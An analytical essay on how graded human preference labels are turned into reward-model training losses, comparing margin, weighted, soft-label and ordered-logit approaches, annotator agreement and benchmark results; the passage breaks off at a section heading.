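The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference mostly define grades by the size of the difference between the two answers. Wang and colleagues told annotators to judge instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. "Much better" applies when only one answer is correct, when only one follows all the instructions, or when there are major differences in readability. "Slightly better" applies only when the answers don't differ in correctness or instruction following. Annotators seem to have followed these definitions. The two helpfulness scores differed by three or four points in 93.4% of the strongest preferences, and by one point in 58.0% of the slight ones.

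The definition of "slightly better", however, mixes the size of a difference with expected agreement, because it covers differences that are minor "or a matter of personal preference". An annotator who follows it should mark the warm answer only slightly better than the blunt one, no matter how strongly they feel. That would keep some divisive pairs out of the top grade and bring the grades closer to what soft labels need, but it would also hide the strength of feeling that the weights are supposed to capture.

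Annotators sometimes mark a slight preference when they have none. The task has no tie option, and the guidelines tell them to choose the shorter response when they find two equal in every other way. Careful annotators will therefore agree almost perfectly on pairs where they prefer neither response. A loss with a margin or soft labels then trains the reward model to score shorter responses higher.

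Forced choice also removes ties, which the tie model relies on. An annotator with a noticing threshold of 1 would call 46% of comparisons between equal responses a tie, but under forced choice must pick a winner. Wang and colleagues forced the choice to make annotators look more closely. Doing so may well lower the threshold, which would weaken the case for a margin, since the margin is the threshold.

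The slight labels look less reliable than the others. Annotators preferred the second response slightly more often than the first, and the published shares show that it won 55.6% of the slight preferences but only 51.6% of the stronger ones. Wang and colleagues mention two possible causes, a recency effect and better models having written more of the second responses. Better models should have produced an excess among the strong preferences too, so the pattern suggests that order influenced close calls. This is modest support for giving slight labels less weight.

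In the official sample pair for "better", both responses are adequate short paragraphs on renewable energy. The justification is that "one could consider" the first response better because it has some extra information. Another annotator could easily call that a slight preference without breaking any rule.

### How far people agree

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance, is 1 when they agree perfectly, and penalizes larger disagreements more. The raw annotations scored 0.489. Keeping the three most similar annotations per task and dropping tasks where those three were too far apart raised it to 0.843, and dropping pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878.

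The higher agreement reflects the filter more than the annotators. Choosing the three closest of several opinions will raise measured agreement even among people who guess. With five annotators, the limit on spread can't exclude anything, because at least three must pick the same response, and three grades on the same side are never more than two points apart. Suppose three annotators prefer response 2, with grades of 3, 3 and 2, and the other two call response 1 much better. The procedure keeps the first three grades, averages them and records a 3. The pair enters the training set as "much better", the same label it would get if all five annotators had agreed on that grade.

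Soft labels should be based on the raw figure, because they predict the choice of the next annotator, who has not been selected for agreeing with the others. The filtered labels fit better with reading grades as the size of a preference. If grades are noisy measurements of a real difference, it makes sense to estimate that difference by averaging similar grades. But dropping averages near zero removes both the smallest differences and the pairs that most divided annotators, which would have helped a tie model estimate its threshold.

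The published kappas combine disagreement about the winner with disagreement about the grade, so they can't be used to tell whether annotators use the scale the same way. None of the losses accounts for who gave the grade. Under weights of 1, 2 and 3, an annotator who calls everything "much better" has three times the influence of one who calls everything "slightly better", even if both see the same differences. With Apple's labels, the ratio is 1.8. Treating grades as votes, or as any shared unit of intensity, assumes that such habits are rare or cancel out.

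The 20–30% disagreement rate in Apple's 2025 report, also titled *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, fits the overall level of the soft labels, but Apple doesn't break it down by grade. Apple also found that graders agree less often on a winner when they find it hard to judge how helpful the responses are. On those pairs at least, lower confidence goes with lower agreement, which is consistent with both the reliability and the forecast readings.

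The accuracy of Llama 2's reward models at each preference grade is the nearest thing to a test of whether annotators agree more on pairs with stronger grades. The table compares the accuracies of Meta's two reward models, one trained mainly for helpfulness and one for safety, with the probabilities Apple assigned to the same four grade labels.

| Grade | Helpfulness model on helpfulness data | Safety model on helpfulness data | Safety model on safety data | Apple's soft label |
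|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 64.6% | 94.3% | 95% |
| Better | 67.5% | 57.5% | 76.3% | 85% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 53.8% | 65.7% | 75% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 52.2% | 55.3% | 65% |

Accuracy rises with the grade in every column, so all the losses rank the grades in the right order. If the first column were the rate at which labels are correct, the flip model would weight the top three grades 2.8 : 1.6 : 1, close to the 3 : 2 : 1 of HelpSteer2-Preference. Apple's soft labels would then be 10 to 18 points too high.

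But a model's accuracy isn't human agreement. The first two columns show this plainly: both models faced the same labels, and their accuracy on "significantly better" pairs differs by 16 points. If a label is right with probability 1 − ε, the model is right with probability c and their errors are independent, the measured accuracy a satisfies

2a − 1 = (2c − 1)(1 − 2ε)

An accuracy of 80.7% could come from a model that is right 88% of the time and labels that are right 90% of the time, or from perfect labels and a weaker model. Close pairs are also harder for the model, so c falls along with the grade and makes the decline in label quality look larger than it is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that model ratings match human ratings less well on examples where annotators disagree, and suggests the reason is that models train mostly on examples with high agreement. Part of the decline could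 therefore come from the training data. However, Meta reports that human agreement is also higher on more distinct responses, though it gives no rates by grade.

Reward-model accuracy on pairs labelled "significantly better" is 94.3% for safety data and 80.7% for helpfulness data. The models must account for some of that difference, but the annotators probably do too, since an unsafe answer is often easier to recognise than an unhelpful one. If so, no single probability for "significantly better" can be right for both kinds of data.

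### Does a loss need an annotator?

A developer can reply that none of this matters, because a loss is a tool for producing a good reward model. The plain loss also makes false assumptions about people, namely that they all share one set of rewards and are equally noisy on every prompt. Afsharrad and colleagues offer a second loss alongside the ordered logit, and say that their second loss "does not assume a specific probabilistic model of human behavior". If the lack of an annotator model doesn't disqualify that loss, it can hardly disqualify the margin loss, though their second loss still learns its thresholds from the data.

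The reply is fair for a developer who only needs a ranking and can measure its quality. But without an annotator model, σ(Δ) has no guaranteed meaning as a probability, so the reward gap loses the unit that made its size interpretable in reinforcement learning. The margins and weights no longer estimate anything, so when the guidelines, the number of grades or the mix of safety and helpfulness data changes, the developer can't infer how to adjust them. The developer also loses a way to find out that the loss is wrong, because held-out grades can contradict a model that assigns a probability to each grade, but not a margin of 2, which makes no prediction about them.

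Deciding which response should rank higher can also require an account of what the grades mean. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. The plain loss gives a gap of 0.41 in favour of A, and margins of 1 and 3 leave it almost unchanged at 0.40. Weights of 1 and 3 give a gap of 0.69 in favour of B, and Apple's labels give a gap of 0.12 in the same direction. Scoring against held-out votes would count A as the better response and the weighted model as wrong, even though its designer may have intended a strong preference to outweigh a slight one.

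## Why are the numbers set by hand, and can they be learned?

Developers set margins, weights and soft labels by hand because none of the three losses can be used to learn them. If training adjusts these numbers along with the rewards, they move to values that make the grades irrelevant. The ordered logit, a statistical model, avoids this because it assigns a probability to every grade and the probabilities must sum to 1. Developers still have to set at least one of its numbers by hand.

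### The published values

| Developer | Type of number | Values, weakest to strongest grade | Reason given for the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touvron and colleagues, small set | Margin | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | None |
| Touvron and colleagues, large set | Margin | 0, 1, 2, 3 | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Margin and weight | 1, 2, 3 | They are the codes of the labels |
| INF | Weight | 1, 3, 10 | Better performance than 1, 2, 3 |
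| Apple | Soft label | 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | A stronger grade needs a higher probability |
| UltraRM | Margin | Rating difference, rescaled to 0–1 | Stable training |
| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* | Margin | Average reward gap of ten models | It measures preference strength |

Most of the values are evenly spaced, and papers give reasons for few of them. Wang and colleagues used the codes for annotators' answers (1, 2 and 3) directly in the loss. Codes only have to put the grades in order, so 1, 5 and 6 would have recorded the same answers equally well. But using 1, 2 and 3 as weights assumes that a "much better" pair should have exactly three times the influence of a "slightly better" one.

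### When the scale changes

Hand-set numbers depend on how many grades the scale has. If NVIDIA added "negligibly better" at the bottom of its scale and numbered the grades from 1 to 4, the weight of "slightly better" would rise from 1 to 2 and that of "much better" from 3 to 4. Suppose three annotators call bread answer A slightly better and one calls B much better. Under the old weights, the two sides balance at 3 each. Under the new weights, the same judgments give A a total of 6 and B a total of 4, so the fitted gap becomes 0.41 in A's favor.

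Soft labels have a similar problem at the top of the scale. Apple's labels rise in steps of 0.1, so a new grade above "significantly better" would need a probability of 1.05. Apple could space five grades evenly between 0.65 and 0.95, but the label for "significantly better" would then drop from 0.95 to 0.875, and its target gap would drop from 2.94 to 1.95. Doubling the length of a rating scale would also roughly double the margins computed from it.

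Redefining the grades can make hand-set numbers unsuitable, even when the number of grades stays the same. If NVIDIA moved pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer from "much better" to "better", the weight of those pairs would fall from 3 to 2, though the errors would matter as much as before. Afsharrad and colleagues call hand-set numbers brittle because developers must retune them whenever the grades change.

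### Why a loss can't choose its own numbers

Treating m(k), w(k) or p(k) as one more parameter and learning it by gradient descent fails for all three losses.

For the margin loss, log(1 + e^(m − Δ)), the derivative with respect to the margin is

∂L/∂m = σ(m − Δ)

This is positive for every gap and every margin, so the loss always falls when m falls. The loss approaches zero as m goes to minus infinity, whatever the rewards are. If the developer forbids negative margins, every margin ends up at zero, which gives the plain loss.

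The scaled loss has the derivative

∂L/∂w = −log σ(Δ)

which is also always positive. Training therefore shrinks every weight to zero, where the loss is zero and the reward model learns nothing. Fixing the average weight at 1 prevents this, but the loss is linear in the weights, so its minimum puts all the weight on the grade with the lowest average loss. That is usually the strongest grade, and the model would ignore all the other pairs.

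For soft labels, the loss can be rewritten as log(1 + e^Δ) − pΔ, so

∂L/∂p = −Δ

The loss is linear in p, so its sum over all pairs with the same grade is lowest at p = 1 if their average gap is positive and at p = 0 if it is negative. If the model ranks the pairs in each grade correctly on average, learning the soft labels would therefore set them all to 1, which again gives the plain loss. Setting every label to 0 and reversing every ranking gives an equally low loss.

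All three failures occur because the loss depends only on the grade that the annotator gave, so training can lower the loss for that grade with no offsetting penalty. A probability model has a built-in penalty, because making one grade more likely makes the others less likely.

Developers can estimate soft labels from data outside the loss, such as the votes of several raters in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*. They could also estimate a label for each preference grade by getting second opinions on a sample of pairs and counting how often the raters agree. They can't estimate margins and weights this way, because neither corresponds to anything they can count.

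### What a search can and can't find

Without a way to learn the numbers, a developer can train several reward models with different values and keep the best. The training loss can't identify the best one, because changing the values changes the loss even when the model's scores stay the same. Suppose a model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other in a pair labeled "much better". Its loss on that pair is 0.13 under the plain loss, 0.23 with a soft label of 0.95, 0.38 with a weight of 3 and 1.31 with a margin of 3.

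The search therefore needs a separate validation measure, and it takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues report that training one Bradley-Terry model with 70 billion parameters takes 8 node-hours, on nodes with eight GPUs. With the weight for "slightly better" fixed at 1, trying five values for each of the other two grades takes 25 runs, or 1,600 GPU-hours. They describe a search over three learning rates but none over the weights.

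Small validation sets make the search unreliable too. HelpSteer2-Preference has 352 validation pairs, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 2.3 points, which is larger than the gain of about half a point from margins in Llama 2. Testing every model on the same pairs makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but in a search over 25 combinations, the best score could still easily be due to chance.

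Binary accuracy, the usual measure, counts how often the reward gap has the right sign, regardless of its size, so multiplying all rewards by ten leaves accuracy unchanged. A model that gives the spelling pair a gap of 0.5 and the two bread answers a gap of 3 scores the same as a model with those gaps swapped, although only the first matches the grades. A developer can use accuracy to find numbers that improve the ranking, but not to tell whether the resulting gaps represent preference strength.

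The plain loss on held-out votes depends on the size of the gap, and a developer can compute it for any reward model. But it measures how well σ(Δ) matches the votes, so it penalises gaps wider than the log-odds, which a margin is meant to produce.

A better test is to predict the grades of held-out pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues measure the average error, counted in grades, and the share of predictions within one grade of the annotator's label. They apply this test to a reward model trained with any of the three losses by freezing the model and then learning the thresholds that divide its reward gaps into grades.

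### The ordered logit

The ordered logit learns those dividing lines, or thresholds, during training. It assumes that an annotator perceives the true reward gap plus random logistic noise and reports the grade whose interval contains the result. Let Δ be r(A) − r(B). Grades run from −K to K, with positive grades for A, negative grades for B and 0 for a tie. For K = 3 there are seven grades and six thresholds:

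ζ₋₃ < ζ₋₂ < ζ₋₁ < ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃

For a positive grade k, ζₖ is the lower boundary of its interval and ζₖ₊₁ the upper one. The top grade has no upper boundary. Negative grades mirror this, so ζ₋₁ is the upper boundary of grade −1, and a tie covers the interval from ζ₋₁ to ζ₁. The noisy gap exceeds a threshold ζ with probability σ(Δ − ζ), which gives

- P(k) = σ(Δ − ζₖ) − σ(Δ − ζₖ₊₁) for 1 ≤ k < K
- P(K) = σ(Δ − ζ_K)
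- P(0) = σ(Δ − ζ₋₁) − σ(Δ − ζ₁)

with the corresponding differences for negative grades. Training minimises −log P(k) for the grade that the annotator gave, adjusting the rewards and the thresholds together.

Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and the gap between the bread answers is 1.

| Grade | Interval of the noisy gap | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better (3) | above 3 | σ(−2) | 11.9% |
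| A better (2) | 1.5 to 3 | σ(−0.5) − σ(−2) | 25.8% |
| A slightly better (1) | 0.5 to 1.5 | σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) | 24.5% |
| Tie (0) | −0.5 to 0.5 | σ(1.5) − σ(0.5) | 19.5% |
| B slightly better (−1) | −1.5 to −0.5 | σ(2.5) − σ(1.5) | 10.7% |
| B better (−2) | −3 to −1.5 | σ(4) − σ(2.5) | 5.8% |
| B much better (−3) | below −3 | 1 − σ(4) | 1.8% |

Adding a grade to this model splits one interval in two. The other thresholds can stay where they are if annotators keep using the other labels as before. Otherwise, training can move the thresholds to fit.

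The grade frequencies show how the data determine the thresholds. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of the overall preferences are zero, about 33% slight and about 45% stronger. A reward model that has learned nothing gives every pair a gap of 0. With symmetric thresholds, the best fit then puts 39% of the probability above ζ₁ and 22.4% above ζ₂, so ζ₁ is 0.45 and ζ₂ is 1.24. As the model learns to tell responses apart, large gaps instead of noise can account for strong grades, and the thresholds move outwards.

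Wang and colleagues dropped the pairs scored zero, which come from split votes rather than reported ties, but Afsharrad and colleagues seem to have kept them. Afsharrad and colleagues have 8,677 training pairs and 448 test pairs, almost exactly the numbers that the published training and validation sets would contain with the zeros restored. The ordered logit can use such pairs as evidence of a small gap, while the plain loss can only use pairs with a winner.

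### Symmetric or free thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues test two versions of the model. The symmetric version sets ζ₋ₖ = −ζₖ and learns K thresholds, and the free version learns all 2K. They prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the two responses changes only the sign of the grade.

They motivate the free version with loss aversion and negativity bias, and suggest that annotators may be more willing to criticise a response strongly than to endorse it strongly. This is a weak argument for this scale because calling A much better than B is the same judgment as calling B much worse than A, so positive and negative grades differ only in which response came first. Free thresholds are instead useful for absorbing an effect of order, such as the excess of slight preferences for the second response in HelpSteer2-Preference. A developer could remove most of that effect from the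 fit by swapping the two responses in a random half of the pairs.

The thresholds must also stay in order, which ordinary gradient descent doesn't guarantee. The solution is to learn the logarithms of the steps between them. In the symmetric version,

ζ₁ = exp(α₁) and ζₖ = ζₖ₋₁ + exp(αₖ)

An exponential is always positive, so any values of α give increasing thresholds. The thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 3 correspond to α values of −0.69, 0 and 0.41. The free version starts from an unrestricted ζ₋K and adds positive steps. A very negative α can still make two thresholds almost equal. Afsharrad and colleagues also considered moving the thresholds back into order, but that requires solving a small optimisation problem after each update.

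### What the margin loss leaves out

For the top grade, −log P(K) is −log σ(Δ − ζ_K), which is exactly the margin loss with m = ζ_K. At lower grades the margin loss is missing something, and the formula for P(k) can be factored to show what:

−log P(k) = −log σ(Δ − ζₖ) − log σ(ζₖ₊₁ − Δ) − log(1 − e^(−(ζₖ₊₁ − ζₖ)))

The first term is the margin loss with m(k) = ζₖ. The second penalises a gap that is too large for the grade. The third penalises narrow intervals and doesn't depend on the rewards. In the example, where the gap Δ is 1, the three terms for "better" are 0.97, 0.13 and 0.25. At a gap of 5, they are 0.03, 2.13 and 0.25. Under the margin loss, "better" therefore means "better or stronger", and a gap of 5 adds almost no loss, while the ordered logit penalises that gap as too large.

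Intermediate grades have an upper boundary, so the loss for a single pair is lowest at a finite gap, the midpoint of the grade's interval. In the example, this is 1 for "slightly better" and 2.25 for "better". A "much better" pair has no upper boundary, so its loss keeps falling as the gap grows. With Apple's soft labels, the loss for the top grade is also lowest at a finite gap.

The thresholds can be learned because adjacent grades share a boundary. Lowering ζ₂ reduces the loss on "better" pairs but raises it on "slightly better" pairs, whose interval ends at ζ₂, so training settles where the two effects balance. With the margin loss, lowering the margin for "better" reduces the loss on those pairs without raising it on any others.

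### The all-threshold loss

Afsharrad and colleagues propose a second loss that compares the gap with every threshold, not just the two around the correct interval. It adds −log σ(Δ − ζ) for each threshold below the interval and −log σ(ζ − Δ) for each threshold above it. For a "better" pair with a gap of 1 and the thresholds used above, the six terms add up to 1.87. The largest term, 0.97, comes from ζ₂ because the gap should exceed that threshold but doesn't.

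Each term in the all-threshold loss is the loss of a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the grade is at least "better". The full loss is a sum of margin losses, with opposing terms for the thresholds that the gap should stay below. The claim that it assumes no probability model therefore needs qualifying. If annotators follow the ordered logit, that model gives the correct probability for each yes-or-no question, so with enough data the all-threshold and ordered logit losses would find the same rewards and thresholds.

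The all-threshold loss and the ordered logit differ, however, in how strongly they correct mistakes. When the model gives a "much better" pair a gap of −3, the gap is on the wrong side of nearly every threshold, and the all-threshold gradient has size 5.2, while the ordered logit's is just under 1. For a "slightly better" pair at the same gap, the all-threshold gradient is 3.2. The all-threshold loss thus resembles a margin and a weight combined, and gives the largest updates to badly misranked pairs with strong grades. Wrong labels at strong grades would do correspondingly more damage.

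The paper's printed all-threshold formula doesn't match the intervals of the ordered logit. It places ζ₁ above the interval for "slightly better", which gives that grade the same loss as a tie. It also never requires a pair to exceed the top threshold. This may be only a notation error, but if the training code follows the printed formula, the method can't distinguish "slightly better" from a tie.

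The paper leaves out a third option, the immediate-threshold loss, because Jason Rennie and Nathan Srebro found in 2005 that it did worse than the all-threshold loss. The immediate-threshold loss penalises only the two boundaries of the correct interval, so it consists of the first two terms in the factored formula. The third term affects only how the thresholds move, so with fixed thresholds this loss gives the reward model exactly the same gradients as the ordered logit.

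### Why rewards and thresholds can grow without limit

Learning the thresholds creates a new problem. Suppose the reward gap for every training pair lies inside the interval for that pair's grade. Multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same c > 1 keeps every gap in its interval but moves it further from the interval's boundaries. The noise stays the same size, so each annotated grade becomes more probable and the loss falls.

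A "better" pair with a gap of 2.25, in the interval from 1.5 to 3, has a probability of 36% and a loss of 1.03. Doubling the gap and both endpoints of the interval lowers the loss to 0.45, and multiplying the original values by ten lowers it to 0.001. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that, for both of their losses, the total loss approaches zero as the multiplier c grows, so no finite solution is best.

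The theorem requires perfectly ordered training data. If one pair lies strictly outside its interval, its loss eventually grows in proportion to c, so increasing c stops reducing the total loss. Contradictory grades on the same pair make a perfect fit impossible. But a large network with one merged grade per pair can come close to memorising the data, especially over the eight passes that Afsharrad and colleagues used. In their runs without a penalty, the thresholds grew throughout training and the rewards of chosen and rejected responses kept moving apart.

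Their remedy is to add a penalty to the loss:

λ × (the sum of the squared thresholds)

It penalises large thresholds, and the thresholds in turn constrain most of the gaps. They say this ensures a finite solution, but the guarantee doesn't cover the top grade. With the thresholds fixed, the loss on a "much better" pair still falls as the gap grows, as it does under the margin loss. The rewards did level off in their penalised runs, at roughly 0 to 2 for chosen responses and −4 to −2 for rejected ones in training. Limited training time and a falling learning rate may have contributed to this.

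### One hand-set number instead of several

The developer has to choose λ, because minimising the penalised training loss would set λ to zero. Afsharrad and colleagues tried 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Values below 0.1 made training unstable, and the best values lay between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset.

That is a wide range for a number that directly affects the thresholds. For example, a scale might have only three options (A better, a tie, B better), with ties making up 22% of the labels and the reward model giving every response the same score. If the developer averages the loss over pairs before adding the penalty, the best thresholds in this case are as follows.

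| λ | Threshold ζ₁ | Predicted share of ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.19 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 5% |

A trained reward model can partly compensate by changing its gaps, so the effect may be smaller in practice. Still, the learned thresholds reflect the penalty as well as the annotators, which weakens the paper's claim that the thresholds give insight into how people distinguish between grades.

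Learning the thresholds still requires choosing a separate learning rate for them and a value for λ. Afsharrad and colleagues set the thresholds' learning rate a thousand times higher than the reward model's. With λ = 0.1, the thresholds stayed stable for a while and then jumped to new values. The team excluded checkpoints saved during the jumps because the rewards were unreliable. With λ = 1, the thresholds settled quickly.

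The ordered logit still has an advantage over hand-set margins. Adding grades doesn't add hand-set values, and λ controls only the overall scale. The data largely determine the relative spacing of the grades, whereas margins of 1, 2 and 3 fix it in advance.

### Is it the first principled framework?

Afsharrad and colleagues present their work as the first principled mathematical framework for using graded preferences in reward-model training. They also write that nobody had applied ordinal regression to preference learning before. The second claim is wrong if preference learning includes the statistics of paired comparisons, the field that produced the Bradley-Terry model.

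*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews models of this kind. In 1992, Alan Agresti showed how to use the ordered logit for comparisons with grades such as strong preference, mild preference and no preference. His model also places symmetric thresholds on the difference between two scores. With three grades, it reduces to Rao and Kupper's 1967 model for ties. When the scale has no tie, as in a forced choice, symmetry sets the middle threshold to zero.

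In one example, Cattelan applies the method to data from 303 students in Vienna, who compared six universities in pairs and could say that they had no preference. She fits a version with normal instead of logistic noise and estimates a threshold of 0.153, which implies that 12% of comparisons between equally attractive universities would end in no preference. For London against Paris, her estimates imply that 61% of students would prefer London, 28% would prefer Paris and 11% would have no preference. The students' actual answers were 61%, 30% and 9%.

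People also use scales differently, a problem that the older literature addresses but Afsharrad and colleagues do not. In 1997, Ulf Böckenholt and William Dillon worked with five-grade comparisons of drinks and cigarette brands and noted that some people use only part of the scale. Later models let the thresholds vary between groups or individuals. For a reward model, this would stop an annotator who calls everything "much better" from having extra influence, but the developer would have to keep each annotator's grades separate.

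Agresti's second proposal, the adjacent-categories model, is close to the annotator model that the scaled loss lacks. It makes the log-odds between neighbouring grades rise linearly with the gap Δ, so the probability of grade k is proportional to exp(kΔ + cₖ), where cₖ reflects how popular the grade is. For a given set of cₖ, the fitted gap for a pair depends only on the average of its grades, counting grades for B as negative. Three votes of 1 for A and one vote of 3 for B average to zero, so the fitted gap is zero, as it is under the scaled loss with weights of 1, 2 and 3. But if 80% of annotators prefer A and everyone uses the strongest grade, the average is 1.8, compared with 0.6 if everyone uses the weakest, and the fitted gap is larger. The scaled loss would give the same gap in both cases because the weight cancels.

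*Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) includes a four-grade version of these models among its standard examples and derives how precisely the scores can be estimated from the data.

The claim to be first is doubtful even within reward modelling, because the probability models of Zhang and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues both date from 2024. However, neither model learns from the data how far apart the grades are. Afsharrad and colleagues seem to have added a way to learn the thresholds together with a neural reward model, and an analysis of what goes wrong without a penalty.

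### Doing without thresholds

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* changes the reward model's output instead. For each response, the language model assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, based on its next-token probabilities for those nine digits. The probability that A beats B is the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. The final reward is the average rating under these probabilities, so the rewards for two responses can differ by at most 8.

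By itself, this method doesn't encode preference strength. Its loss on a single pair is lowest when the chosen response is certain to get a 9 and the rejected one a 1, whatever grade the annotator gave. The strength comes from additional labels of good, normal or bad for each response, for which training favours ratings of 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3, respectively. The first version counted every combination of ratings within the correct ranges equally, which left no incentive to separate the responses further. The final version extends the permitted combinations to restore that incentive.

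The method replaces graded comparisons with grades for single responses, so it doesn't use labels such as "slightly better". The developer still sets the rating scale and the ranges by hand, but these numbers are easier to interpret than a margin because each range corresponds to a described level of quality.

*ResponseRank* (2025) uses only the order of preference strengths. If an annotator calls one preference clear and another slight, the method treats the first as stronger but doesn't assume by how much. It compares grades only within the work of the same annotator, so annotators can use the scale differently. On MultiPref, this version scored 0.6 points higher than the plain loss on RewardBench, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The paper suggests that the annotators' grades were noisy and that too few sets of comparisons contained both clear and slight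 preferences.

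## Which method works best in experiments, and how far can the results be trusted?

No loss is consistently best. Among the three losses with hand-set numbers, the scaled loss has a slightly better record than the margin loss, and soft labels do worst on average. The ordered logit with symmetric thresholds beats all three on average in the one paper that tests it. Most of these differences are no larger than the expected variation between training runs, and few experiments repeat a run. The best evidence that grades help comes from an experiment with six runs per method, in which graded margins improved a model's ranking and a constant margin did not.

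### Three losses on a 70-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on HelpSteer2-Preference with the plain, margin and scaled losses. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The Chat category pairs good responses with bad ones, Chat-Hard pairs great responses with good ones, Safety pairs refusals with compliance, and Reasoning pairs correct with incorrect maths and code. The overall score is the mean of the four category scores.

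They also trained models with each loss starting from a regression model that already predicted how helpful a single response was on a scale from 0 to 4. The category scores in the table are for the models trained from scratch.

| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall, from scratch | Overall, from regression model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
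| Margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss scores highest from both starting points. When training from scratch, most of its lead comes from Chat-Hard, where it beats the plain loss by 3.2 points and the margin loss by 5.0. Wang and colleagues consider this category the closest to their training data, so one would expect the grades to help there. But part of Chat-Hard uses GPT-4's judgments as the correct answers, so some of the score measures agreement with GPT-4.

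The regression model scores 93.0 before any training on comparisons. Further training with the scaled loss raises the score by 0.7 points, the margin loss leaves it unchanged, and the plain loss lowers it by 0.3. Ratings of single responses therefore seem to be about as useful as graded comparisons, and the two together work slightly better than either alone.

This work's score of 94.1, which topped the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024, isn't evidence about the loss, because Wang and colleagues got it with ExPO, a technique that extends the change in a model's weights during training further in the same direction. They searched for the best extension in steps of 0.01, and applied ExPO only to the scaled model because the other two hadn't improved on the regression model.

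A score of 92% on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about half a point, which would normally give some confidence in a lead of 1.2 points, but each score here comes from one training run. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every ten updates, ran RewardBench on the last one and the three with the lowest validation loss, and reported the highest score. They also tried three learning rates per loss. This selection inflates all the scores and leaves no independent test, though it doesn't obviously favour one loss.

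One of their checks suggests that the scores move easily. After learning that 42 of their roughly 10,000 prompts overlapped with RewardBench, they removed those prompts and retrained the scaled model, and its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. The drop may be due to contamination or chance, but it is more than half of the scaled loss's 0.7-point lead over the margin loss from that starting point.

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 also change the loss much more when used as margins than when used as weights, so smaller margins might have worked better.

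### Twelve comparisons

Afsharrad and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained three language models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr) on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, which uses the same seven grades. They tested each reward model on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model can detect subtle errors and ignore style. The table gives the overall score in per cent, with the best in each row in bold.

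| Benchmark, dataset, base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordered logit, symmetric | Ordered logit, free | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
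| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 | 61.6 | **65.8** |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | **64.7** | 58.0 | 60.1 |
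| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | **63.7** | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | **67.6** | 66.6 | 64.8 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Mistral | **62.0** | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 56.5 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | **61.5** | 56.3 | 55.3 |
| Mean of the twelve | 69.1 | 69.4 | 66.8 | 71.1 | 67.6 | 68.0 |

Among the three hand-set losses, the scaled loss leads in five rows, the margin loss in four and soft labels in three. The means of the margin and scaled losses are only 0.3 points apart, so these results are no reason to prefer either. On HelpSteer2, the best hand-set loss differs by base model: the margin loss for Llama, the scaled loss for Mistral and soft labels for Zephyr.

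The symmetric ordered logit has the highest score in seven rows, a hand-set loss in four and the all-threshold loss in one. The symmetric ordered logit scores higher than the margin loss in nine rows and ties with it in one, and it scores higher than the scaled loss in nine rows and soft labels in eleven. A developer who had to choose one loss in advance would have done best with it. Trying all three hand-set losses and keeping the best would have worked almost as well, scoring only 0.2 points lower on average.

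The twelve rows provide less evidence than they appear to, because each method's results come from only six trained models, each tested on two benchmarks. The benchmarks agree on which of the six methods is best in only two of the six cases.

Learned thresholds alone don't seem to explain the symmetric version's lead. The other two methods in the table that learn their thresholds, the ordered logit with free thresholds and the all-threshold loss, have lower averages than the margin and scaled losses. Afsharrad and colleagues take the symmetric version's 3.5-point advantage over the free one as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. But if preferences are symmetric, the free thresholds can settle at symmetric values, and estimating three extra numbers from thousands of pairs should reduce accuracy very little. The gap more likely comes from how the free version trains, or from chance.

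### Tuning, seeds and the missing baseline

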